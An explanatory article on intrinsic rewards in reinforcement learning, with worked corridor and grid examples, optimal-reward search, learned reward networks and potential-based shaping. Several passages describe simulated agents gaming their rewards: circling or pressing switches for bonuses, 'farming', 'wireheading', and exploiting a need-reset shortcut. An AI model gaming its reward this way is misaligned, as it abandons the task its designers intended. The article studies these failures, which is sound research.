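# Intrinsic rewards used only as learning signals in reinforcement learning

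## Rewards, values and what it means for a signal to be a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. The reward usually stands for something the designer wants, such as a won game or a robot that reaches a door. Many designers also add intrinsic rewards, for instance for reaching an unfamiliar place or for an event that the agent failed to predict. They hope these rewards will help the agent learn the real task faster, or learn one that it would otherwise never solve. They don't value unfamiliar places or failed predictions for their own sake.

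An intrinsic reward is still a reward, and reinforcement learning produces agents that collect reward. Whether an agent can learn from a signal without coming to pursue it depends on how the learning algorithm uses the signal and on what "pursue" means.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. The state is the room the robot is in. In each room it has two actions, left and right, and moving left from A leaves it in A. The designer wants the robot to leave, so stepping from C through the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step earns 0. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, such as always going right or tossing a coin in each room.

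The robot tries to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in A and walks straight out has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it turns back once from B to A before leaving, the reward arrives two steps later and the return falls to about 0.66. An optimal policy has the highest possible return under a stated reward, so changing the reward can change which policy is optimal. Here the optimal policy is to go right everywhere.

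The robot does not know these returns in advance, so it learns a value function that estimates the return it can expect from each state. For a robot that always goes right, the correct values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Entering C earns no reward, but C has a high value because the exit is next to it. Values are predictions of future rewards, which define the robot's goal.

### Updating a value estimate

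Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to learn such values. Suppose the robot moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is its current estimate for s. The part r + γV(s′) is a newer estimate of the return from s, built from one reward that the robot has really received and its old guess about everything after that. The error δ is the gap between the newer estimate and the old one. The robot then adds a fraction of δ, the step size, to V(s). The value beyond the exit is always 0, since the episode is over.

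Let all estimates start at 0, let the step size be 0.5, and let the robot walk straight out each time. In the first episode the moves from A to B and from B to C give δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. The move through the exit gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. In the second episode the move from B to C gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(B) rises to 0.225, although that move earned no reward. The effect of the exit spreads back one room per episode:

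| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

An agent can use these numbers to choose actions by moving towards states with higher values. It can also use δ directly, making the action it just took more likely in future if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

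Until the robot first reaches the exit by chance, every δ is 0 and it learns nothing. With three rooms this happens soon, but in a long corridor it may never happen. Suppose B also has a lamp, and the robot has a third action there, pressing the lamp's switch. The designer adds a bonus of 0.05 whenever the brightness of the camera image changes, which only the lamp can cause. The first press gives δ = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.05, so the robot learns something before it has found the exit. But the update uses a single number r, so a reward of 0.05 has the same effect whether it comes from the lamp or the exit, and V(B) doesn't record which rewards contributed to it.

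### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The reward for leaving is the task reward, which much of the literature calls extrinsic reward. It defines success, and the designer uses it to judge the final policy. The lamp bonus is an intrinsic reward, an extra reward that the designer computes only to help the agent learn, not as a goal. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) lists surprise, curiosity, information gain, control over features of the input and diversity among the things researchers have rewarded this way.

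Such a reward has no real-world meaning in the sense that the designer does not want more of it for its own sake. If the task result stayed the same, the designer would not value additional pixel changes or surprise. The signal may still measure something real, as a brightness meter does, and it may correlate with progress on the task.

Some intrinsic rewards also depend on what the agent has learned so far, unlike the lamp bonus in the corridor, which never fades. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell, a ball and a toy monkey. The agent received a reward for changes in light and sound that it had not predicted. The reward was a constant times one minus the probability that the agent's model gave to the event. With the constant at 1, the reward was 1 for an event that the model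 rated impossible and fell to 0.1 once the model gave that event a probability of 0.9. After enough repetitions the agent got "bored", as the paper puts it, and moved on to something else.

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) trace the term to Harlow's 1950 report on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. They also clear up a confusion about its meaning. All of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, arise inside the animal, so intrinsic rewards cannot be distinguished from extrinsic ones by where they arise.

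The other confusion is between intrinsic rewards and learned values. Clark Hull's older theory held that animals explore because exploring has led to food or safety in the past. The appeal of exploring would then be a learned prediction, like V(C) in the corridor. The evidence that Singh, Lewis and colleagues review counts against this. Rats crossed electrified grids to reach new spaces, and children explore very soon after birth. The chance to explore also stays attractive without further pairing with food, whereas a learned association fades unless something renews it. Similarly, if the designer removes the reward at the corridor's exit, V(C) falls back towards 0 with further experience, while the lamp still gives a reward of 0.05 per press.

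The same authors find "no hard and fast features" that separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward, only a difference of degree. They reason that evolution favours whichever rewards make a learning animal most successful at reproducing. Sex is more directly related to that success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

The designer of an engineered agent can draw the line that evolution does not, by stating what counts as success. Intrinsic rewards still differ by degree in how closely they track the task. A bonus for entering C would nearly always mark progress towards the exit, a bonus for entering any unvisited room would often do so, and the lamp bonus never does. The designer may care equally little about all three for their own sake.

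### How an intrinsic reward enters learning

Using an intrinsic reward only internally means letting it affect what the agent learns but not what counts as success. Designers can attempt this in several ways.

The simplest way to combine an intrinsic reward with a task reward is to add them. The agent trains on R + βF, where R is the task reward, F the intrinsic reward and β a weight that the designer picks. In reward shaping, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes it, the agent trains on this sum while the designer evaluates performance on R alone. Only the designer makes that distinction, since the learning rule receives only the sum. Bahrpeyma illustrates the consequence with a well-known 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles,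 collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of arriving.

A designer can also add F in a form that cancels over time. The robot receives an amount on entering a promising state and loses it, suitably discounted, on leaving, so it gains nothing by going round in circles. Alternatively, the agent can learn about F with a separate value function or policy, which keeps the intrinsic reward out of its estimates for the task. The playroom agent of 2004, an early and partial example, learned a value function for each skill and another for its overall behaviour, and used the intrinsic reward only in the one for overall behaviour.

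Bahrpeyma's classification is broader. It includes methods that add to the task reward, replace it, or redistribute it over the steps of an episode. It also includes methods that leave the task reward unchanged and instead affect action choice, training updates or task selection. Replacement is the extreme case for intrinsic rewards, because an agent can train on F alone.

### Three senses of "treated as a goal"

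The worry that an agent will treat an intrinsic reward as a goal may mean any of three things. In the definitions below, "the combined reward" is the total reward the agent trains on.

1. The best policy under the combined reward sacrifices the task for the signal. Example: with a lamp bonus of 0.2, the highest return comes from pressing the switch for ever and never leaving.
2. The best policy under the combined reward still does the task, but the learner ends up with a policy that collects the signal and fails at the task, where the same training without that source of reward would have succeeded. Example: with a bonus of 0.05 leaving is still best, but a robot that finds the switch first keeps pressing it and never discovers the exit.
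3. The trained agent represents the signal internally and chooses actions by predicting their effect on it. Example: with learning switched off and the lamp broken, the robot works a window blind that it never touched in training, because it predicts that the bonus will follow.

Sense 1 depends on the reward, the environment and the discount factor, so we can work it out without training an agent. With a bonus of size b, pressing for ever from room B earns b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = b / (1 − 0.9) = 10b. Leaving from B earns 0.9, so pressing is better when b exceeds 0.09. At b = 0.2 pressing earns 2, and even a robot in C, one step from the exit, does better to walk back to the lamp (0.9 × 2 = 1.8) than to leave (1). The result also depends on the discount factor. A bonus of 0.05 is too small to make pressing optimal at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 pressing for ever earns 5 and leaving earns 0.99,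 so it becomes optimal to abandon the task.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the same trap in terms of terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which people want for what they lead to. In their three-state example, a stopover on the way to a large reward gives a reward one-twentieth as large. When the large reward is big enough and hard enough to reach again, the best policy is to stay at the stopover permanently.

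Sense 2 describes what a particular learning algorithm does after a particular amount of training. It can occur in the robot with the 0.05 bonus because the robot's estimate for pressing climbs towards 0.5 while its estimates for moves it has hardly tried stay near 0. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested agents that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and that earned an intrinsic reward for relieving artificial "needs". When the agents also had an action that simply reset the needs, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. Yet in each of the 200 sampled layouts that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more combined reward than any policy that failed at it.

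In that study, the best policy uses the reset action once or twice per episode, and each use lowers the task reward, which lies between 0 and 1, by about 0.0014. A delay this small does not count as sacrificing the task in sense 1, which requires the policy to give up the task or a large part of the return available from it. The policies that failed stayed close to random choice, so sense 2 covers agents that fail at the task because of a signal without becoming skilled at collecting it.

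Senses 1 and 2 can't both apply to the same training set-up, because sense 2 requires that the best policy still does the task. Sense 3 is independent of both. A robot that stores one number for each action in each room may press the switch all day because training reinforced that action, but nothing in its table describes a bonus or predicts what would produce one. Showing that a signal is a goal in sense 3 requires evidence about how the agent chooses its actions, or about what it does when its usual way of getting the signal stops working.

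Two further terms describe unintended ways for an agent to obtain a signal, and either behavior can occur under any of the three senses. Metoyer uses "farming" for repeating a rewarded cycle in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again, and "wireheading" for tampering with the agent's own reward channel. Farming is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward while failing at what the reward was meant to promote. The robot at the lamp switch is farming, but it would be wireheading if it covered its camera with a flickering film.

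The difference matters especially for sense 3. A robot that plans for flickering light and a robot that plans for a higher bonus count behave alike as long as the lamp is the only source of both. They behave differently once they have a way to raise the count in the dark.

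## Why a reward with no meaning in the world might help

An intrinsic reward can lead an agent away from its task, so a designer needs a reason to add one. One possible reason is that the robot in the corridor, given only the task reward, learns nothing until it reaches the exit by chance. Singh and colleagues generalized this kind of observation into the optimal reward framework, which applies to any agent that cannot learn or plan perfectly.

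### The optimal-reward argument

The argument has three premises.

1. An agent with limited time, memory or planning learns a policy that depends on the reward it trains on. Even if it trains on the task reward, it may end up doing badly at the task.
2. The designer can score any candidate reward by letting the agent learn from it and measuring the task result.
3. The task reward is one of the candidates.

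The candidate with the highest score therefore does at least as well at the task as the task reward does. As a formula, the designer looks for

r* = argmax over r ∈ C of E[G(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩.

C is the set of candidate rewards, and argmax picks the one that makes the quantity after it largest. M is an environment drawn at random from P, the distribution of environments in which the agent should do well. A(r) is the agent, with all its limits, learning from the reward r. Its whole life in M, including the early stages when it performs poorly, produces a history h, and G(h) is the task score of that history. E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. G does not use the agent's discount factor and can be a simple total, such as the amount of food eaten.

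The conclusion is true by definition, because the highest number in a set cannot be lower than any other number in it. But it doesn't guarantee a useful improvement. The best candidate may be only as good as the task reward, or finding it may take more effort than the improvement justifies. It may do better on average but worse in some environments. And a designer who estimates the scores from a few noisy runs may pick a candidate that is actually worse than the task reward.

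### Worms in three corridors

Singh and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. Walls between the rows turn them into dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the right-hand end of one. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Its task score is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

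The bird learns a model of its world by counting. If it has taken an action in some state ten times and landed in a particular next state seven times, it estimates the probability of that next state as 0.7. Before every move, it works out the best plan under this model. The weakness is that a state includes only the bird's position, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is on its square, and not which corridors it has just checked.

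The candidate rewards had the form

r = w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part pays 0 for an action that the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 the formula gives the task reward. The results are averages over 200 random sequences of worm positions:

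| Reward | w₁ (eating) | w₂ (actions not taken recently) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the task reward, the bird eats about one worm in its life. After that meal, its model predicts food at the place where it ate, the only place it has found any. The next worm is always in another corridor, where the bird has no reason to go according to its model, so it gets stuck. A bird that moves at random at least wanders into the other corridors. The best reward makes the bird visit them systematically, because it rewards actions the bird has not taken for a while. Eating still needs a positive weight, or the bird would eat only by accident.

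A bird with a better memory would not need the intrinsic reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps and added an agent that keeps track of the corridors it has checked since its last meal. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird ate 0.075 with the best intrinsic reward, about two thirds as many, and 0.006 when it acted at random.

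The gain requires a lasting change in the bird's behavior. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged could not produce this gain. Under the task reward and the bird's faulty model, the optimal plan leaves the bird stuck.

### When the limits disappear

The first premise is that agents are limited, so the benefit should disappear when the limits do. Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the bird see the worm from anywhere and varying how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9. They searched for the best reward separately at each depth. No position in this grid requires looking more than 8 steps ahead, so from depth 8 onwards the bird was in effect unlimited. The task reward then led to optimal behaviour, so no other reward could do better. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, and the reward has no effect. At the depths in between, the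 intrinsic reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, intrinsic rewards help less as agents improve.

A short life can also limit what an agent learns from the task reward. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of its life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step while a box was half open and −0.05 per step otherwise. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes while they were still empty, and was ready when the food came. Given enough time in an unchanging world, it could have learned to find and open boxes from the task reward.

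Which reward helps depends on what is wrong with the agent. Sorg and colleagues also built a world with a dark room two squares long, where the agent could not tell the squares apart. With the task reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward put a large negative weight on places where the agent's model kept making errors, the reverse of a curiosity bonus, which rewards failed predictions. The agent then took the long way round the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that takes that route.

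Each of these problems could also have been fixed directly, by giving the agent a memory, a deeper search, a longer lifetime, or a better sensor. An intrinsic reward is useful when the direct fix is unavailable or harder than finding the reward.

### What the search costs

The formula leaves out the computation needed to find r*. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) separated two claims that earlier work had treated as one. "Weak mitigation" means that a better reward than the task reward exists. "Strong mitigation" means that a designer with a fixed amount of computation does better by using part of it to find such a reward than by using all of it to plan for the task.

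The test of the stronger claim used a two-part agent, in which a critic chooses rewards based on the task results they bring and an actor plans to maximize those rewards. Both parts share one computing budget. In a small foraging world, including the critic improved results when the budget was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, it was better to use all the computing time for deeper planning, and an agent with only the task reward acted optimally when it planned 11 steps ahead.

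The result also held in the board game Othello, where the critic learned how much a piece on each square should count. With the deepest search, the two-part agent took nearly twice as long per move as an ordinary agent, but it still scored better against a fixed opponent when the two agents had equal time per move.

In a simulated taxi task, a critic that searched for one reward to use in all situations performed poorly. A critic that chose a reward for each situation did well when the planner had a correct model of the world, but not when the planner had to learn the model at the same time.

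A search that takes too much computation to justify for one agent can still be worthwhile if designers reuse the reward often enough. The reward must then work beyond the environments in which they found it, which the formula does not guarantee. Sorg and colleagues ran a small test of this by using the reward chosen for the dark-room world in a second world, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and vice versa.

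| Reward | Dark room, worms per step | Fan, worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Chosen for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Chosen for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that goes the long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both rewards carried over with almost no loss. But the two worlds have the same structure. Each contains one spot that the agent's model gets wrong and that the agent should avoid. The test therefore provides little evidence about tasks that differ in more than the reason to avoid that spot.

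### What the agent itself pursues

In this framework, the designer chooses a reward to suit the task, and the agent pursues whatever reward it is given. In the worm experiment, 409 worms add about 409 × 0.147 = 60 to the bird's total reward over its life. Actions it has not taken recently can earn it up to 0.989 on each of 10,000 steps. An action it last took ten steps ago gives a reward of 0.89, six times as much as a worm. The bird's value estimates therefore mainly predict how much reward it will get from actions it has not taken recently.

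This fits poorly with using intrinsic rewards only as learning signals, because the designer judges success by worms alone but the agent has no separate estimate of the task return. Sorg and colleagues accept this. They argue that a limited agent should often have different goals from its designer, though most research assumes the goals should be the same. Bratman and colleagues describe the arrangement as in effect "misleading" the agent about the true objective.

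The selection keeps the reward in line with the task only for the agent and environments used in selecting it. Small differences between candidate rewards mattered in the box experiment, where some led the agent to keep both boxes open more of the time than the best reward did, but to eat less as a result. A later change in the agent could matter too. If the forgetful bird acquired a memory, it would still be rewarded for fresh activity it no longer needed. Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth, so their results do not show what happens when an agent becomes more capable but keeps its old reward.

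Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues agree with this advice for rewards that a designer writes by intuition. They claim only that an extensive search can find rewards that contain knowledge about how to achieve the task and still improve the result. Exploration bonuses that no one has checked against the task lack the support of such a search, and some outweigh the task reward.

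### Learning the reward by gradient ascent

Trying 54,000 rewards one by one is feasible only for tiny problems. A designer can instead use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the reward's parameters in the direction that raises the task return fastest. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) did this for planning agents while they were running. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy.

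In the 2018 method one neural network holds the policy and another computes the intrinsic reward. Call their parameters θ and η. After each batch of experience the algorithm makes two updates:

θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J_sum(θ)

η′ = η + κ ∇η J_task(θ′)

J_sum is the expected return from the task reward plus the weighted intrinsic reward, J_task is the expected return from the task reward alone, and α and κ are step sizes. ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The updates change the policy to increase the combined reward, and change the intrinsic reward to make the updated policy better at the task.

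The parameters η affect the task return only through the policy update, so the chain rule gives

∇η J_task = ∇θ′ J_task × ∇η θ′.

The first factor measures how a change in the policy update affects the task return, and the second measures how a change in the intrinsic reward would have altered that update. In the corridor, a higher intrinsic reward for going right from B would make the robot go right more often, which raises the task return, so the algorithm increases that reward. A higher reward for pressing the lamp switch would make the robot press it more often and leave later, so the algorithm decreases that reward. The method still requires the robot to find the task reward sometimes. If the robot never reaches the exit, every task return it samples is 0, which provides no signal for training the reward network.

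Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari video games, with 50 million steps of training per run. It beat training on the game score alone in all 15, by more than ten percent in 9. A cruder alternative, a constant bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stays alive, did better than the learned reward in *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*. The comparison with score-only training also favoured the learned reward, because for each game they reported the best of several settings of the new method, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings.

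They then tested five simulated bodies that had to learn to move, with the task reward held back and delivered every 20 steps, and did no tuning for individual bodies. The learned reward helped four of them and made the fifth, the four-legged Ant, worse. In a further test, the policy trained on the learned intrinsic reward alone. Compared with training on both rewards, it did about as well on three bodies, worse on one and better on another. An agent can therefore learn a task entirely from an intrinsic reward, provided that the task return is still used to correct that reward.

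In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the 2018 method on small grid tasks. It did poorly when the task reward arrived ten steps late, and also when the agent had to drink before it could eat but earned task reward only for eating. Their own method did better. It builds the intrinsic reward from a list of events that the designer supplies, such as eating and drinking, and adjusts that reward until it pushes the policy in nearly the same direction as the task reward does.

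The 2018 method also accounts for the effect of only one policy update, which is too short a horizon to reward exploration whose benefits come many episodes later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) instead trained the reward over many "lifetimes", each a complete training run that starts from a random policy. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone, and the algorithm adjusts that reward to raise the total task reward over the lifetime. The reward network takes the entire history of the lifetime as input, so the rewards it gives can change as the agent gains experience.

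In one set of rooms, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The agent received the learned reward for visiting new places until it found the goal, and after that only for going back to it. Two standard exploration bonuses kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal. In another task, the agent had to fetch a key, worth nothing in itself, before it could open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward were rewarded for fetching the key and explored almost optimally, whereas agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. In a third task, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent less committed to the object that was about to lose its value.

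The learned rewards also helped agents they had not been tuned to, including agents with reversed movement actions, added diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. A rival method called RL², which carries over a trained policy instead of a reward, learned faster under the original conditions but generalized poorly once the actions changed meaning. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is because a policy contains knowledge of how to act, while a reward contains knowledge of what to aim for. If they are right, a reward carries over well because it gives each new agent something to aim for, even though a reward used only as a learning signal was not supposed to do that.

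Learning the reward takes a lot of computation. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace the reward's effect through all of them, so the algorithm traces it through a limited number and estimates the rest.

### Found by search, broken by a shortcut

In later work, Oh and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had discovered an entire learning rule that outperformed existing ones on Atari, and Ma and colleagues had language models write reward code. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) reviews this work and returns to rewards small enough to read. It is one of the few studies to test the same reward found by search both on a new task and against a new exploit. Metoyer published the search protocol and all the planned tests before there were any search results.

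The candidates are sets of artificial drives. An agent in a grid world has four needs, which seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something and opening or closing a door or box relieve. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It has a weight w, a relief (how far one event lowers it) and a refill rate (how fast it grows back), which makes twelve parameters in all. The total drive is

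V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²,

and the intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. The agent trains on the sum of this and the task reward.

Random search and CMA-ES each tried 120 candidates. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that concentrates its later draws around candidates that have scored well. Each candidate was used to train agents on two tasks, fetching a key to get through a door (DoorKey) and unlocking a door to pick up an object (UnlockPickup), with three random seeds per task. This took 1,440 training runs. Retesting the three finalists from each method on ten fresh seeds per task added 120, for a total of 1,560. The score was the average success rate over the whole of training, so both fast learning and final skill raised it.

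The retest reversed the ranking. The three CMA-ES finalists fell from 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 to 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497, while the three random finalists rose from 0.610, 0.584 and 0.510 to 0.632, 0.626 and 0.619. The highest of many noisy scores tend to be lucky ones, which may explain the falls but does not explain the rises. Metoyer notes that the fresh seeds may have differed in difficulty. Either way, three runs per task were too few to rank good candidates, which is a practical weakness in the second premise.

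Metoyer then trained 20 new agents per task with the winner from each method. A third task, KeyCorridor, had played no part in the search. In it the agent must find a key in a side room and open a locked door to reach its target. The table gives the average success rate over training, with the number of the 20 runs that solved the task in brackets:

| Added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) |
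|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Bonus for novelty within the episode | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Winner of the random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Winner of CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Hand-designed satiation reward | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The searched drives helped on KeyCorridor, a task outside the search. The CMA-ES winner clearly beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the random-search winner, though it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. The hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier study solved it in all 20. That reward had an advantage on this task because Metoyer had designed it to respond only to picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start, and its need for the door kept growing until the agent opened it. On UnlockPickup, where the same reward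 used generic events, it did far worse than either searched reward.

The parameters of the CMA-ES winner may explain the gap. Its needs for picking up, dropping and opening are each emptied by one event and never refill, so only the first event of each kind in an episode is rewarded. The first pickup, for example, lowers V by 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158, and later pickups bring no reward. Because KeyCorridor has several doors, an agent may use up the reward for opening on an ordinary door and then get nothing for the locked one. Metoyer offers this as an untested explanation. The hand-designed reward differed in two ways at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

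The result is weak mitigation in Bratman and colleagues' terms, because the search used about 3.1 billion steps of experience to find rewards for agents that then trained for 2 million steps each, and Metoyer did not give the task-only agents a comparable budget. The search cost only about $22 of computing, but the tasks were tiny.

In the last test, Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner and gave half of them a shortcut that had not existed during the search, an action that set all four needs to zero. Taking this action on the first step gives a reward equal to the whole initial drive, which is (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) × 0.25 = 0.64. Because this reward is positive, Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse. The average success rate fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20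 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents trained on the task reward alone had a success rate of 0.286.

The agents had little to gain from the shortcut. No policy can collect more than 0.64 from the needs in an episode, and agents averaged 0.592 without the reset action and 0.637 with it. An agent that pressed once and then solved the task would have earned more than any agent that failed at it, so the collapse belongs to sense 2. But a press also empties the needs that would have rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which removes the guidance that made the drives useful. Near the end of training, the agents pressed on only 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice among seven actions, and the rest of their behaviour was still close to random. A similar collapse occurred in Metoyer's earlier study of a bounded satiation reward.

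The search could not have prevented this, because it did not penalize candidates for being easy to reset. In theory, the random-search winner has the same weakness, since it gives a reward of 0.175 for a reset on the first step, but Metoyer did not test it. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the environments in which designers select a reward. A search could then favour drives that give no advantage to resetting, but this would cover only the exploits that someone thought to include.

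## Shaping terms that cancel out over time

No policy can gain an advantage over another by collecting shaping terms that cancel out over time. This can be proved for every environment, so a designer doesn't need to run a search to check it.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential Φ (phi), a number that the designer assigns to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus the discounted change in potential:

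F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever potentials the designer picks, a policy is optimal with this extra term exactly when it is optimal without it.

To prove this, add up the discounted shaping terms along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so the sum telescopes. Only the first and last terms remain, and in a task that never ends, the last term goes to 0 because γᵀ does. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

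The argument applies to every policy, not only the best one. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If a policy's return is 0.01 below the best under the task reward, it is also 0.01 below the best under the shaped reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the task reward, other than adding a shaping term that cancels out over time or multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still find other safe changes.

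The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The shaping term uses the same γ as the agent's return.
- The potential depends only on the state and stays fixed during training. The state includes everything that affects what happens next.
- If the task can go on for ever, the potentials stay within fixed bounds.
- If episodes end, the potential is 0 at the end.
- If γ = 1, every policy eventually reaches a final state that gives no further reward.

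### A loop that pays and a loop that does not

Consider a world with two states, A and B, and a goal. A leads only to B. From B, the agent can step to the goal, which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go back to A, which earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

To help the agent find B, a designer adds a plain bonus of 0.5 each time the agent enters it. An agent that loops from B collects the first bonus on its second step and another every two steps after that. Its return is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, compared with 1 for finishing. With this bonus, the optimal policy never reaches the goal. This is sense 1 of treating a signal as a goal, and it is why the simulated cyclist of 1998 rode in circles.

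Suppose the designer now sets Φ(B) = 0.5, with Φ = 0 at A and at the goal. Entering B from A adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, nearly as much as the plain bonus, but leaving B subtracts 0.5, whichever way the agent goes. One round from B to A and back gives a return of −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095, and looping forever gives −0.095 / (1 − 0.81) = −0.5. Going from B to the goal gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

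| Starting from B | Task reward only | Plain bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go back once, then finish | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Loop for ever | 0 | 2.37 | −0.5 |

Each number in the last column is 0.5 lower than the task return in the same row, so the gap between finishing and looping is 1 again.

The same world shows why the potential has to be 0 at the end of an episode. Suppose B also has a trapdoor that ends the episode without any task reward, and the designer gives the state below it a potential of 2. Falling through is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is more than finishing the task is worth. Because the episode is over, no later step subtracts the 1.8 that came from the trapdoor state's potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the remedy to Grześ, who in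 2017 set the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

The plain bonus for B depends only on the state, and it changes the optimal policy. This contradicts a claim in a recent paper. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) gives agents a bonus for being in states that resemble an expert's, and argues in an appendix, citing Ng and colleagues, that a bonus of this kind cannot change the optimal policy. If the agent earns the bonus for being in B instead of entering B, as in the appendix, looping is worth 2.63 and finishing 1.5.

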